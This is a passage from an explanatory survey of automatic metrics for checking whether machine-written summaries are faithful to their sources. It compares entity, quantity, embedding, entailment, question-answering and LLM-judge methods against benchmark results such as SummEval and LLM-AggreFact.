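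The table shows correlations with SummEval's human scores. The first two columns use average scores for 16 summarisation systems, and the last uses scores for 1,600 individual summaries. MiniCheck is an entailment-based checker.

| Metric | Consistency, system level | Average of four qualities, system level | Consistency, summary level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation index | 0.51 | 0.56 | not reported |
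| Entity index | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| Quantity index | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| CHI | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| MiniCheck | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

CHI's correlation with consistency, the only rating that measures faithfulness, was 0.25, about half that of the relation index. Adding the entity and quantity indices to the relation index therefore made the metric worse at ranking systems by faithfulness. The paper's headline result, CHI's 0.66, is the highest figure in the middle column, which averages consistency with coherence, fluency and relevance.

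The relation index's correlation of 0.51 is encouraging, but 16 systems are too few for a firm conclusion. Its rough 95% range is about 0 to 0.8, and the entity index's is about −0.4 to 0.6. MiniCheck was clearly better than CHI for judging a single summary. It was less useful for ranking systems because it gave seven of the 16 a perfect score.

A medical example shows that the entity index depends on wording. A good summary used synonyms such as "heart attack" for "myocardial infarction", while a bad one contained invented medical conditions. The index scored the bad summary higher, at 0.298 against 0.272. Using UMLS, a medical database that groups different names for the same concept, corrected the ranking, with 0.470 for the good summary and 0.345 for the bad one. The composite score still put the bad summary slightly ahead, at 0.357 against 0.353. Across 50 medical articles, UMLS raised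 the entity index by an average of only 0.007.

### Wrong numbers

Numbers need their own matching rules because a summary may reasonably round a figure, convert its units or add two figures together. CHI's quantity index accepts four kinds of match:

- The values are equal after normalisation, such as "2,500" and "2.5K".
- The values differ by no more than 5%, such as 2,487,000 and "approximately 2.5 million".
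- The summary's value follows from the source by arithmetic. If revenue was $1.2 billion in the first quarter and $1.3 billion in the second, $2.5 billion is correct for the half-year.
- Two expressions refer to the same date, such as "last Tuesday" and the calendar date.

The 5% rule suits rounded totals but is too loose for exact figures. Taken literally, it would match the years 2014 and 2019, which differ by only 0.25%.

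The program also records what each number refers to, but uses this only to choose between possible matches. If a summary gives the first quarter's $1.2 billion as the second quarter's revenue, the number still matches, which is the same weakness an entity score has.

Zhao, Cohen and Webber (2020), in *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, had already tried to check numbers in context, including dates, times, percentages, sums of money, measurements, ordinals and other counts. One of their examples is an article about a volcano that had just erupted and had killed more than a dozen people when it erupted in 2014. A machine summary attributed at least 11 deaths to the new eruption.

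They trained their program, HERMAN, on XSum reference summaries and on copies in which they had replaced a quantity with another of the same type from the article. It identified the altered summaries with about 80% accuracy. This result may be misleading, because every replacement came from the article but many of the original numbers did not. About 55% of XSum's summaries contain a quantity, yet fewer than 16% of those in the test set have one that also appears in the article. A program could therefore do well by treating numbers found in the article as false.

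Zhao and colleagues also used HERMAN to choose among several summaries of the same article. Three volunteers compared its choice with the original summary for 37 articles. All three agreed on 19, preferring HERMAN's choice for 12 and the original for seven, a split that could easily be due to chance.

In one of those articles, a tax on insurance was about to rise from 6% to 9.5%. The original summary gave the increase in car insurance premiums as 9%, and HERMAN's choice gave it as 9.5%. All three volunteers preferred HERMAN's choice because its number was in the article. Both summaries were wrong, because 9.5% was the new tax rate, an increase of 3.5 percentage points. To detect this error, a program would have to compare the numbers' values, what they measure, and whether each is a level or a change.

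## What do embeddings, entailment and question answering add?

Relation metrics depend on a program that extracts relations correctly, and they struggle when two texts word the same fact differently. Three other families of metric work on ordinary text instead. To see what each can detect, take the invented source from earlier:

> Minister Ana Silva said Norbank would buy Eurofin. Norbank's chief, Erik Dahl, denied that jobs would be lost.

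Two false summaries of it have a source precision of 1:

- Role swap: "Ana Silva said Eurofin would buy Norbank."
- Wrong speaker: "Erik Dahl said Norbank would buy Eurofin."

### Embedding similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents meaning. Programs usually compare two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The language model BERT gives each token an embedding that depends on the words around it, so "bank" has a different embedding in "river bank" than in "bank loan".

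*BERTScore* (2019) uses these embeddings to compare a machine-written text with a reference, but the calculation also works with a source document. Let sᵢⱼ be the similarity between token i of the summary and token j of the source. If the summary has m tokens, then:

BERTScore precision = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ sᵢⱼ

BERTScore precision pairs each summary token with its closest source token and averages the similarities of the pairs. Recall pairs each source token with its closest summary token, so it falls when the summary leaves something out. *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (Guo, Clavel and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses precision to compare a summary with its article.

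In the summary that swaps the roles, "Eurofin" matches "Eurofin" in the source and "Norbank" matches "Norbank". Their embeddings differ slightly from those in the source because the surrounding words have changed, but they are still close. In the summary with the wrong speaker, "Dahl" matches "Dahl" in the second sentence of the source. The formula does not require neighbouring words in the summary to match neighbouring words in the source, so both summaries are likely to score well.

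Averaging also hides errors in only a few tokens. If 19 of a summary's 20 tokens have a perfect match and the one false token has a similarity of 0.8, the summary scores 0.99. A faithful paraphrase in which every token has a similarity of 0.9 scores only 0.90.

Opposites and different numbers often have similar embeddings, because language models learn meaning from context. "Profits rose" and "profits fell" appear in the same kinds of article, as do "in 2014" and "in 2019". *FEQA* gives an example in which a shared subject was enough for a BERTScore of 0.83. The source sentence described the black poplar as one of the rarest native trees in the UK, and the summary claimed that Northern Ireland's trees were on a Welsh list of the year's best trees.

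ESTIME uses embeddings to look for contradictions instead of similarity. Vasilyev and Bohannon (2021), in *Estimation of Summary-to-Text Inconsistency by Mismatched Embeddings*, describe the method:

1. Hide a token in the summary and have BERT calculate an embedding for the gap from the surrounding words.
2. Do the same for every token in the source.
3. For each gap in the summary, find the gap in the source with the most similar embedding.
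4. Count an inconsistency if the two hidden tokens differ.

If ESTIME hides the speaker's name in the summary sentence "Erik Dahl said Norbank would buy Eurofin", the closest gap in the source should be the one before "said Norbank would buy Eurofin". The name hidden there is Silva, so ESTIME counts an error. It could catch the role swap the same way, by matching the gap before "would buy" in each text.

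On SummEval, ESTIME's summary-level Spearman correlation with consistency was 0.37, the highest of the metrics that Vasilyev and Bohannon tested. They point out that machine summaries often copy long passages from the source, which makes matching contexts easy to find. But when they replaced three words with plausible alternatives in each of 2,000 human-written summaries, ESTIME's correlation with the presence of errors was only 0.17, though the other metrics did worse.

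### Shared names can outweigh false relations

Some models represent a whole text with one embedding. In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) tested whether such embeddings distinguish a changed fact from a change of style. For each original text, a language model wrote a faithful but wordier version and a near-copy with one false detail, such as beryllium in place of magnesium. With the embedding model F2LLM-v2-80M, the false copy was closer to the original than the faithful version was in 99.58% of 8,327 cases. The average similarity to the original was 0.992 for the false copies and 0.827 for the faithful versions.

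This was a hard test because the faithful rewrites were on average about five times as long as the originals. But length explains only part of the result, since the false copies were still closer on average in the quarter of cases where the rewrites had expanded least.

Adeola then trained the model to place faithful rewrites closer to the original than false copies. The resulting model, FOF-80M, ranked only 29.4% of pairs correctly, up from 0.42%.

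Training also made some errors harder to detect. One SummEval summary combined names from an article about Liverpool football club with false claims about a player. Experts rated it 2 out of 5 for consistency, but training raised its FOF-80M similarity from 0.41 to 0.89. Adeola calls this "entity overpowering", meaning that shared names outweigh false relations. However, training lowered the similarity from 0.87 to 0.64 for another summary that experts rated 2, which misreported the club a footballer wanted to play for.

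FOF-80M also penalised omissions. An accurate summary with a perfect expert rating scored 0.45 because the article contained further details. Across SummEval, the correlation with consistency fell from 0.21 before training to 0.02 afterwards. Faithfulness depends on whether a summary leaves out facts or adds them, and cosine similarity can't distinguish the two because it is symmetric.

### Entailment and the choice of text unit

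An entailment model gives a probability to each of three labels (entailed, contradicted or neutral). Entailment runs in only one direction, so a summary need not lose points for omissions.

*QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the calculation with a two-sentence source, "The Knicks beat the Rockets. The fans were excited." The false summary is "The Knicks beat the Bucks."

| Source sentence | Contradicts | Neither | Supports |
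|---|---|---|---|
| The Knicks beat the Rockets. | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| The fans were excited. | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.08 |

The usual rule takes the highest support from any source sentence, which here is 0.08. For a summary with several sentences, the program averages these maximums:

Score = (1/N) Σⱼ maxᵢ pᵢⱼ

N is the number of summary sentences, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that source sentence i supports summary sentence j.

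A perfect entailment model would reject both false summaries of the Norbank source. Silva's statement that Norbank would buy Eurofin doesn't support the reverse purchase, and neither source sentence says that Dahl announced a purchase. Real models can be misled by shared words. *FEQA* found almost no correlation between an older entailment model's scores and human judgements, and suggests that such models rely on word overlap. Later models did much better. Fischer and colleagues ran a ranking test that Falke and colleagues had created in 2019, and one model was right for 88.5% of the 373 sentence pairs.

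Most entailment models learn from pairs of single sentences, but a source document may have dozens. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) identified this mismatch in *SummaC* as a reason for earlier poor results. They split both texts into sentences, scored every source-summary pair and trained a small network, SummaC-Conv, to combine the scores. It uses the whole distribution of support scores for each summary sentence, not just the highest. Its balanced accuracy on six collections of summaries was 74.4%, about five points above earlier work.

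Splitting the text into sentences may have mattered more than the trained combination of scores. When Fabbri and colleagues repeated the comparison with corrected labels for one collection, SummaC-Conv reached 74.3%. An ordinary sentence-level model that used the simple maximum reached 75.7%, while two models that read the whole document at once reached 70.4% and 68.5%.

Comparing single sentences can miss support that is spread across several source sentences. If a source says "Erik Dahl runs Norbank. He resigned on Monday", neither sentence alone supports "Norbank's chief resigned". Averaging the sentence scores can also hide a false statement. A summary with three well-supported sentences at 0.95 and one false sentence at 0.05 scores 0.725, more than a faithful summary whose four sentences each get 0.70. A program that is meant to detect any false statement should therefore keep the individual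 sentence scores.

### Training a checker on false summaries

Researchers have also trained entailment models specifically to check summaries. This requires many examples of false statements, which are expensive to collect by hand.

FactCC, introduced in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019), used simple rules to create its training examples. To make incorrect examples, a program took a sentence from an article and swapped a name, number or pronoun, or added or removed a negation. In one case, it replaced the name of the football coach Guy Luzon with another name from the article, producing "Charlton coach Bordeaux had said". For correct examples, it either kept the original sentence or paraphrased it by translating it into another language and back.

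Errors like these teach a model about wrong speakers, but they cover only some of the ways a summary can be false. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* calls this kind of training data "entity-centric" because most of the changes affect names and noun phrases. FactCC also has difficulty with summaries that heavily reword the source, according to *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization*.

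AlignScore, released in 2023, was trained on much more varied data. Its 4.7 million training examples came from seven kinds of task, including entailment, question answering, fact verification and paraphrase detection (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024, *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*). AlignScore divides the source into passages of about 350 tokens and compares each summary sentence with every passage. It keeps each sentence's highest score and averages these scores across the summary. This lets it check a summary sentence against facts from several neighbouring source sentences, but it still can't combine facts from different passages.

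Training on more data did not make AlignScore reliable on small changes. It scored a claim about "Marie Louise" 0.99, and 0.97 after Wang and colleagues misspelled the name as "Mari Louze". For a claim about mountains 2,000 feet high, removing the comma from "2,000" lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.02. To train their own checker, LIM-RA, Wang and colleagues cleaned the training data, used about a tenth as much, and added examples with altered names and numbers. LIM-RA scored the claim with the misspelled name 0.44 and the claim without the comma 0.86.

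*MiniCheck* (2024) used GPT-4, rather than rule-based swaps, to create realistic errors for training. The training examples require a checker to examine each fact in a claim and combine information from several sentences. The resulting 770-million-parameter model matched GPT-4's accuracy at about 1/400 of the cost.

A larger version, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, was a standard scorer in 2025. Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) used it in *PrefixNLI* to compare each summary sentence with the entire source, and reported the share of sentences it classified as supported. This avoids splitting the source, and a yes-or-no decision for each sentence is easier to interpret than an average of probabilities. Older checkers are still in use, such as SummaC in the 2026 study of Indian court judgments.

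### Checking a sentence before it is finished

Harary and colleagues also developed a checker that can find an error while a model is still writing. They count an unfinished text as entailed if some sensible ending would make the whole text follow from the source.

The beginning "Ana Silva said Eurofin would" is still acceptable, because it could continue "be bought by Norbank". If the next word is "buy", no sensible ending can make the statement faithful. Similarly, "Erik Dahl said" could continue with his denial of job losses, but no continuation of "Erik Dahl said Norbank would buy" would match anything in the source.

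To create training examples, the researchers located the first unsupported phrase in each false summary. They labelled every prefix of the summary that ended before this phrase as entailed, and every prefix that included all of it as not entailed. They left out prefixes that ended partway through the phrase because the correct label was unclear. They then trained MiniTruePrefixes, a Llama model with one billion parameters, on these examples.

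MiniTruePrefixes had an F1 of 78.1 for finding unfaithful text in unfinished versions of summaries to which a language model had added errors, compared with 72.9 for the 770-million-parameter MiniCheck. The gap was wider on naturally occurring errors, 47.6 against 33.3, but both scores were low.

The checker can also steer the writing. At each step, it estimates the probability p that the text would still be entailed after each likely next token. If p is below 0.5, the program changes the token's score ℓ, from which the model calculates the token's probability:

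ℓ ← ℓ + λ log(p / (1 − p))

The logarithm is negative when p is below 0.5, so the token becomes less likely. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1 and p = 0.1, the token's weight falls to a ninth of its previous value.

With this guidance, Bespoke-MiniCheck accepted 82.4% of the XSum summary sentences written by a three-billion-parameter Llama model, up from 76.2%. The unguided eight-billion-parameter model reached 81.5%. One entailment model guided the writing and another judged it, so the gain might partly reflect biases they share. But separate ratings by GPT-4.1 also improved, from 3.34 to 3.59, just below the larger model's 3.63. With the Llama models, guided generation took 1.4 to 2.9 times as long as ordinary generation.

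### Question answering

Question-answering metrics turn a summary into a quiz about its source. Most follow the same steps:

1. Select phrases from the summary as expected answers, usually names and noun phrases.
2. Generate a question for each phrase.
3. Answer the questions using only the source.
4. Compare these answers with the expected ones and average the results.

For the wrong speaker, the phrase "Erik Dahl" leads to the question "Who said Norbank would buy Eurofin?" The answer in the source is "Ana Silva", which doesn't match. For the role swap, the phrase "Eurofin" leads to the question "Who would buy Norbank?" The source has no answer to this, and a good program should report that.

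FEQA and QAGS, both from 2020, measure agreement by the words that two answers share. QAGS answers each question from the summary as well as the article, rather than relying on the selected phrase. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, which introduced QAGS, includes a real example of a wrong attribution. In a summary of a rugby article, Kevin Sinfield scored his first try of the season. When asked who had scored it, the program answered "Kevin Sinfield" from the summary and "Joel Moon" from the article.

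On CNN/DailyMail summaries, QAGS scores correlated with human judgements at 0.55, about twice the correlation for BERTScore used with references. On XSum the correlation was only 0.17, even though the researchers had put each article's introductory sentence back into the source to supply missing facts. QAGS was right for 72.1% of the 373 sentence pairs, well below the later entailment result.

*QuestEval* (2021) adds questions generated from the source and checks whether the summary answers them. *QFS-Composer* (2026), which summarises texts in less-resourced languages, explains that a separate component of QuestEval weights the source questions by importance. The source questions measure coverage, so a faithful summary can lose points by leaving something out. Only the questions generated from the summary are useful for judging faithfulness alone.

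Fabbri and colleagues tested each step separately and combined the best choices in QAFactEval, which had a balanced accuracy of 77.5% on their validation data. Changing the program that answered the questions made little difference, but requiring answers to match exactly lowered accuracy to 68.4%, and using a weaker question generator lowered it to 67.0%. The best generator wrote long questions that copied much of the summary's wording.

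### How the entity blind spot returns

The phrases selected as answers limit what a question-answering metric can test. When Fabbri and colleagues selected only named entities as answers, accuracy fell from 77.5% to 66.4%. This gave about three answers per summary, compared with more than ten under the other selection rules.

Noun phrases help, but they don't cover verbs, tenses or negations. For the false summary "Ana Silva said Norbank had bought Eurofin", the selected phrases would produce these questions:

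| Question | Answer expected from the summary | Likely answer from the source |
|---|---|---|
| Who said Norbank had bought Eurofin? | Ana Silva | Ana Silva |
| Who had bought Eurofin? | Norbank | Norbank |
| What had Norbank bought? | Eurofin | Eurofin |

A strict program would mark all three questions unanswerable because the source describes only a planned purchase, but one that ignores the tense would give the summary a perfect score.

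Question answering can miss even a role swap. The source doesn't answer the question "What would Eurofin buy?", but a program that must give an answer might pick "Norbank", the other company in the sentence. This matches the answer expected from the false summary. Fabbri and colleagues describe this risk for any phrase that occurs in both texts in different contexts. QAFactEval therefore scores a question as zero if its answering program finds it unanswerable. Without this rule, accuracy fell to 72.1%.

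In *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett found that about 26% of the wrong tokens in their summaries lay outside names and noun phrases. They left these tokens out of their main test, so its results overstate how well question answering locates errors.

The test checked whether a wrong answer shows which phrase is false, a supposed advantage of these metrics. QuestEval and QAFactEval often judged whole summaries reasonably well but were poor at finding the false phrases. A simple program that flagged words missing from the source did better at this on all three sets of summaries. That program couldn't have found a role swap, so it probably did well because many of the errors were additions.

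Question answering failed largely because the questions repeated the summary's errors. One source described a collection of matchbox labels, and the summary added that the author had been collecting them "for the past 15 years". The question generated to check "matchbox labels" might be "What have I been collecting for 15 years?" The source doesn't mention 15 years, so the question is unanswerable and the metric marks the correct phrase as false. For the false XSum summaries in one collection, 93% of QAFactEval's questions repeated at least one unsupported addition.

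Shorter questions repeat fewer of the summary's errors but can be ambiguous. For example, the question "Where was there heavy rain?" could be used to check "Cambridgeshire" in a summary about floods. The source also mentioned Norfolk and Lincolnshire, so the question-answering program gave those instead. Adding "in the early hours of Friday" made the question unanswerable because the summary had added that time without support from the source.

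Kamoi and colleagues had people write 2,186 questions of different lengths, but no length worked better overall than automatically generated ones. Choosing the best question for each phrase did help, but that required already knowing where the errors were. The researchers recommend entailment instead. They argue that a long question containing nearly the whole sentence is already a weak entailment test, with the extra step of comparing answers, which can go wrong.

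### Comparing the methods on the same summaries

Early studies disagreed about which family was best. *FEQA* reported correlations of 0.32 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.26 on XSum for its own metric, and close to zero for entailment. Pagnoni and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in their FRANK comparison.

The table shows partial Pearson correlations between the metrics' scores and human judgements. These correlations remove average differences between summarisation programs and between datasets. Otherwise, a metric could look good just by giving low scores to every summary from a weak program.

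| Metric | Signal | All summaries | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore precision | Embeddings | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| FactCC | Entailment | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| Goyal and Durrett's arcs | Entailment of each grammatical link | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| ROUGE-1 | Words shared with a reference | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| QAGS | Question answering | 0.06 | 0.13 | −0.02 |
| FEQA | Question answering | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.02 |

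All the correlations were low. The ranking of the metrics also depends on the statistic, since FactCC had a higher Spearman correlation (0.30) than BERTScore (0.24). On CNN/DailyMail, the entailment metrics and QAGS worked better on summaries from older programs than on those from pretrained models. Pagnoni and colleagues suggest that the artificial errors used in training were more like the older programs' mistakes.

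To compare error types, they removed one group of errors at a time and measured how each metric's correlation changed. Most of BERTScore's correlation came from information that annotators couldn't verify in the source, and it was weak on wrong predicates, participants and circumstances. FactCC was best at detecting those. Both question-answering metrics correlated negatively with discourse errors, meaning wrong references and wrong links between statements. The arc method did best on discourse errors, even though its 128-token limit cut off part of many articles.

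That last result did not hold up well when Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with a newer version of the arc method, trained on human labels, and a slightly different way of isolating each error type. The newer version detected unverifiable information well but discourse errors poorly. BERTScore and BARTScore, which measures how likely the model BART is to generate the summary from the source, also generally did worst on discourse errors.

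A more recent comparison by Wang and colleagues includes PAWS, which tests word order directly. PAWS is a collection of sentence pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning, often because two words are swapped. The table gives each metric's AUC for telling faithful texts from unfaithful ones, where 0.5 is chance.

| Metric | PAWS sentence pairs | Machine summaries, five collections | Summaries with errors inserted by a language model |
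|---|---|---|---|
| Entity matching | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| QuestEval | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| QAFactEval | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| SummaC | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| AlignScore | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| LIM-RA | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

Entity matching was barely better than chance on PAWS, as expected of a score that ignores how names are connected. AlignScore and LIM-RA had an advantage there because their training data included PAWS examples. SummaC and QAFactEval also judged many of the swaps correctly but did much worse on the inserted errors, while the more broadly trained checkers kept most of their accuracy on those errors.

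## How well do language models judge faithfulness?

Unlike AlignScore and similar checkers, a general language model can judge summaries without special training. It needs only a prompt containing the source document, the summary and a description of what counts as an error. Because it processes both texts together, it can in principle detect a statement attributed to the wrong speaker, a reversed purchase or an invented cause.

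### Whole summaries, sentences and claims

The simplest prompt asks a model to score the summary as a whole. *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a model rate a summary from 1 to 5 for clarity, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and explain each rating in a sentence or two. An accuracy rating of 4 doesn't show which statement is false. The prompt also asks whether the summary contains "the same information" as the document, which a model could take to include coverage.

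A judge can instead give a verdict on each sentence. In FineSurE, a 2024 method, a model receives definitions of several error types, then labels each sentence as faithful or not, names the type of any error and explains its decision. The share of sentences labelled faithful can then be the summary's score. Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators*, adapted this prompt and found that presenting the sentences one at a time helped.

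Even a single sentence can be partly true. FActScore, a metric from 2023, therefore splits a text into short claims, or "atomic facts", and checks each one. Huang and Lane (2026), in *SHAM-Bench*, describe its use on biographies written by GPT-3.5, with Wikipedia as the evidence. With the source document in place of Wikipedia, the same procedure measures faithfulness:

Claim score = number of supported claims / number of claims

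The judge in *HalluScan* (2026) uses this formula, but its prompt refers to general knowledge as well as the source, so a true claim that is missing from the source could count as supported. The original FActScore program returns only the overall share of supported claims, so Peisakhovsky and colleagues had to add steps to find out which parts of a summary were wrong.

To see what splitting can and can't detect, suppose the Norbank story also gives the order of events:

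> Minister Ana Silva said on Tuesday that Norbank would buy Eurofin. A day earlier, Norbank's chief, Erik Dahl, had denied that jobs would be lost.

A false summary reads: "Erik Dahl said Norbank would buy Eurofin. He then denied that jobs would be lost." It has the wrong speaker in the first sentence and the wrong order in the second. A program might split it into two claims:

| Claim | Does the source support it? |
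|---|---|
| Erik Dahl said Norbank would buy Eurofin. | No, Silva said it |
| Erik Dahl denied that jobs would be lost. | Yes |

The claim score is 1/2, and the table shows the wrong speaker, an error that source precision would miss. The program had to replace "he" with a name so that the second claim could be checked on its own. It also dropped the word "then".

With the speaker corrected, the summary reads, "Ana Silva said Norbank would buy Eurofin. Erik Dahl then denied that jobs would be lost." The source supports both claims, so the score is 2/2, although the order is still wrong. The score would also be 2/2 if the summary had "as a result" instead of "then", which would invent a cause. To catch either error, the program would have to write the link as a third claim, such as "Dahl's denial came after Silva's statement".

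Splitting a summary into claims that are too small can also hide an attribution to the wrong speaker. "Erik Dahl made a statement" and "Norbank would buy Eurofin" are both acceptable on their own, but neither records who announced the purchase. Like a score based on triples, a claim score can't detect errors in anything the splitting step leaves out.

Splitting claims has brought only small gains. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, had GPT-4.1 split the claims in 12 test sets and ran ten checkers on the results. The checkers' average scores changed by −0.2 to +0.5 points. Many of the texts were already single sentences, so there was little to split. Zhong and Litman (2025), in *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency*, found that claim-splitting methods did no better on longer texts than checkers that scored whole sentences.

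### Judges that argue, vote or explain

Min and colleagues used a debate to help people label the summaries in their multi-domain benchmark. Three copies of Llama-3.1-70B examined each summary sentence. The Advocate presented evidence that the sentence was faithful, and the Skeptic presented evidence that it wasn't and named the type of error. The Adjudicator checked both arguments against the source and proposed a label. Human annotators read all of this before choosing the final label.

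Two experts later relabelled 624 sentences from this benchmark and 624 from UniSumEval, an earlier benchmark whose annotators saw only one machine opinion. The original labels had a balanced accuracy of 92.8% in the new benchmark and 80.1% in UniSumEval. About 95% of the wrong labels in UniSumEval agreed with the machine's suggestion, so the annotators probably trusted it too much. The two benchmarks contain different summaries, which may explain part of the gap. The comparison also doesn't measure how accurate the Adjudicator would be without people.

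Other designs combine several verdicts on the same summary. Nguyen and colleagues tried averaging several judges' scores, taking a majority vote, and having another model read the judges' reasons and decide. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) describes a judge for financial summaries whose prompt lists ten error types, including facts attributed to the wrong entity, invented causes and events in the wrong order. GPT-4.1 judges each summary twice, and the summary counts as unfaithful if GPT-4.1 judges it unfaithful either time.

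Flagging a summary as unfaithful when either of two verdicts flags it catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. Suppose each verdict misses 30% of unfaithful summaries and wrongly flags 10% of faithful ones, and the mistakes are independent. Accepting a flag from either verdict lowers the miss rate to 9% (0.3 × 0.3) but raises the false alarm rate to 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). Requiring a flag from both lowers the false alarm rate to 1% but raises the miss rate to 51%. Two runs of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so these changes would be smaller in practice.

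In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) describe a system of the same name that their company sells. It uses models from three different providers. Two inexpensive models read every claim and its parts, and a larger general model also reads the claim unless the first two are both confident that the source supports it. Evidence against a claim counts only if two of the models agree on it.

#### Small judges trained to explain their verdicts

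FaithLens is a model with eight billion parameters that gives a verdict and an explanation. Si and colleagues trained it in four steps:

1. DeepSeek-V3.2, a large reasoning model, wrote verdicts and explanations for existing training examples.
2. The researchers discarded examples with a wrong verdict, an explanation that didn't make the small model more confident in the right answer, or little benefit for a varied set of other examples. This reduced the data from 52,000 examples to 28,000.
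3. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the examples that remained.
4. They continued with reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for a correct verdict, for the right format and for an explanation that led an untrained Llama-3.1-8B to the correct verdict.

Across the 12 test sets, FaithLens had an average macro-F1 of 86.4, compared with 86.1 for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.2 and 80.7 for MiniCheck. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. Without the filtering in step 2, FaithLens's average fell to 81.2, and without reinforcement learning it fell to 82.6.

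People compared 120 of FaithLens's explanations with GPT-4o's. They found FaithLens's more informative in 47% of cases and less informative in 12%, but slightly less readable overall. The reward in step 4 favours explanations that lead another model to the right answer. Such an explanation can be useful to a reader even if it doesn't accurately describe how FaithLens reached its verdict.

#### Judges trained on corrupted summaries

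Alfano and colleagues trained judges without human labels, using summaries that a language model had written and corrupted. They compared two ways of making a false summary. In the direct method, the model adds a specific type of error to each sentence of a faithful summary. In the indirect method, it rewrites the source document so that every sentence contradicts the original, then summarises the altered document. This second summary reads like an ordinary one but is unfaithful to the original document.

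The judge then assesses each sentence and explains its verdict. Verdicts that match the expected label are used to train the next version of the judge, and the process repeats. The expected labels can be wrong, because a summary labeled faithful may contain a mistake.

The indirect method produced the best judges, ahead of planting errors type by type. On tests in seven languages, training raised the average balanced accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 65.1% to 77.4% and that of Gemma-2-9B from 75.6% to 78.5%. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters reached 80.0% without this training. Training only on English helped more on average than training on a mixture of languages.

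### Results on shared benchmarks

LLM-AggreFact is a public benchmark of 29,320 claims from 11 collections. Each claim comes with a document and a human label. Four of the collections consist of summaries, and most of the others contain answers to questions. A system's score is its balanced accuracy on each collection, averaged over all 11. The table gives GauntletScore's results and the five highest averages on the public leaderboard as of 15 November 2026, as reported by Hobbs and Hinson.

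| System | Average of 11 | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | Interviews | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 79.5 | 76.5 | 75.0 | 74.7 | 80.4 |
| nimble-v4-max | 79.5 | 67.6 | 78.6 | 73.3 | 82.4 |
| Clef | 79.0 | 67.3 | 75.7 | 75.3 | 81.1 |
| Decider v1.2 | 78.7 | 65.5 | 77.9 | 72.4 | 80.3 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 78.7 | 67.2 | 75.5 | 74.5 | 83.7 |
| d1-ultra | 78.5 | 63.9 | 77.6 | 74.4 | 79.9 |

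The five leaderboard systems are "decision models", a type released in 2026 that answers closed questions with probabilities instead of writing text. The differences between the averages mean little, because the 95% interval for GauntletScore runs from 78.5 to 80.5.

Systems with similar averages can make different mistakes. GauntletScore accepted 81.9% of supported claims and caught 77.2% of unsupported ones. One of its two inexpensive models, used alone, accepted 89.1% but caught only 66.6%. To see what this means for a user, suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are unsupported. That rate is plausible, since Hobbs and Hinson cite an October 2026 leaderboard on which the newest models from four leading companies had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2%.

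| | One decision model | GauntletScore |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims caught, out of 100 | 67 | 77 |
| Supported claims wrongly flagged, out of 900 | 98 | 163 |
| Share of flagged claims that are unsupported | 40% | 32% |
| Share of accepted claims that are unsupported | 4% | 3% |

Either system would reduce the share of unsupported claims from 10% to 3% or 4%. But most of the flags would be false alarms, so a person would still have to check them.

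The CNN/DailyMail column is especially relevant because those summaries have several sentences and often only one wrong detail. The single inexpensive model caught 21 of the 57 unsupported summaries, and GauntletScore caught 33. GauntletScore was right about 15 summaries that the single model got wrong, eight of them because it read one sentence at a time. The extra errors it caught included swapped sides and wrong times or quantities. AI agents did this error analysis, and no person checked it.

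The elaborate design may not be necessary. Hobbs and Hinson also prompted the larger general model once for each of 2,992 claims. It scored 79.6, compared with 80.0 for the full system on the same claims, a difference well within the margin of error. On the CNN/DailyMail summaries it scored 75.0, far above the decision models' results on the full set.

#### FaithBench

FaithBench contains 750 summaries that ten language models wrote from 75 passages. Annotators marked doubtful parts of the summaries as unwanted, benign or questionable. Huang and Lane included 745 of the summaries in SHAM-Bench, which tests whether a detector can find the exact words that lack support.

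Across all of SHAM-Bench's summaries, GPT-5-mini with a plain prompt scored an F1 of 0.495 at finding these words, and the best trained detector, LettuceDetect, scored 0.541. More than half of the summaries were written by programs from about 2020, so these are not FaithBench scores. The trained detectors did much better on data like their training data. One scored 0.835 on summaries from the collection it was trained on, but 0.469 on all the summaries. GPT-5-mini's results varied least across the benchmark's six tasks, which also include translation and question answering.

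Researchers also use FaithBench to compare summarisation programs, scoring the summaries with automatic checkers. In *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*, Wang, Wang and Xu (2026) scored BART's summaries of FaithBench passages with five checkers. The scores ranged from 80.1 with FactCC to 97.3 with FactKB, with FaithLens and MiniCheck both near 87. A figure such as "97% faithful" therefore means little without the name of the checker.

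#### Errors in the human labels

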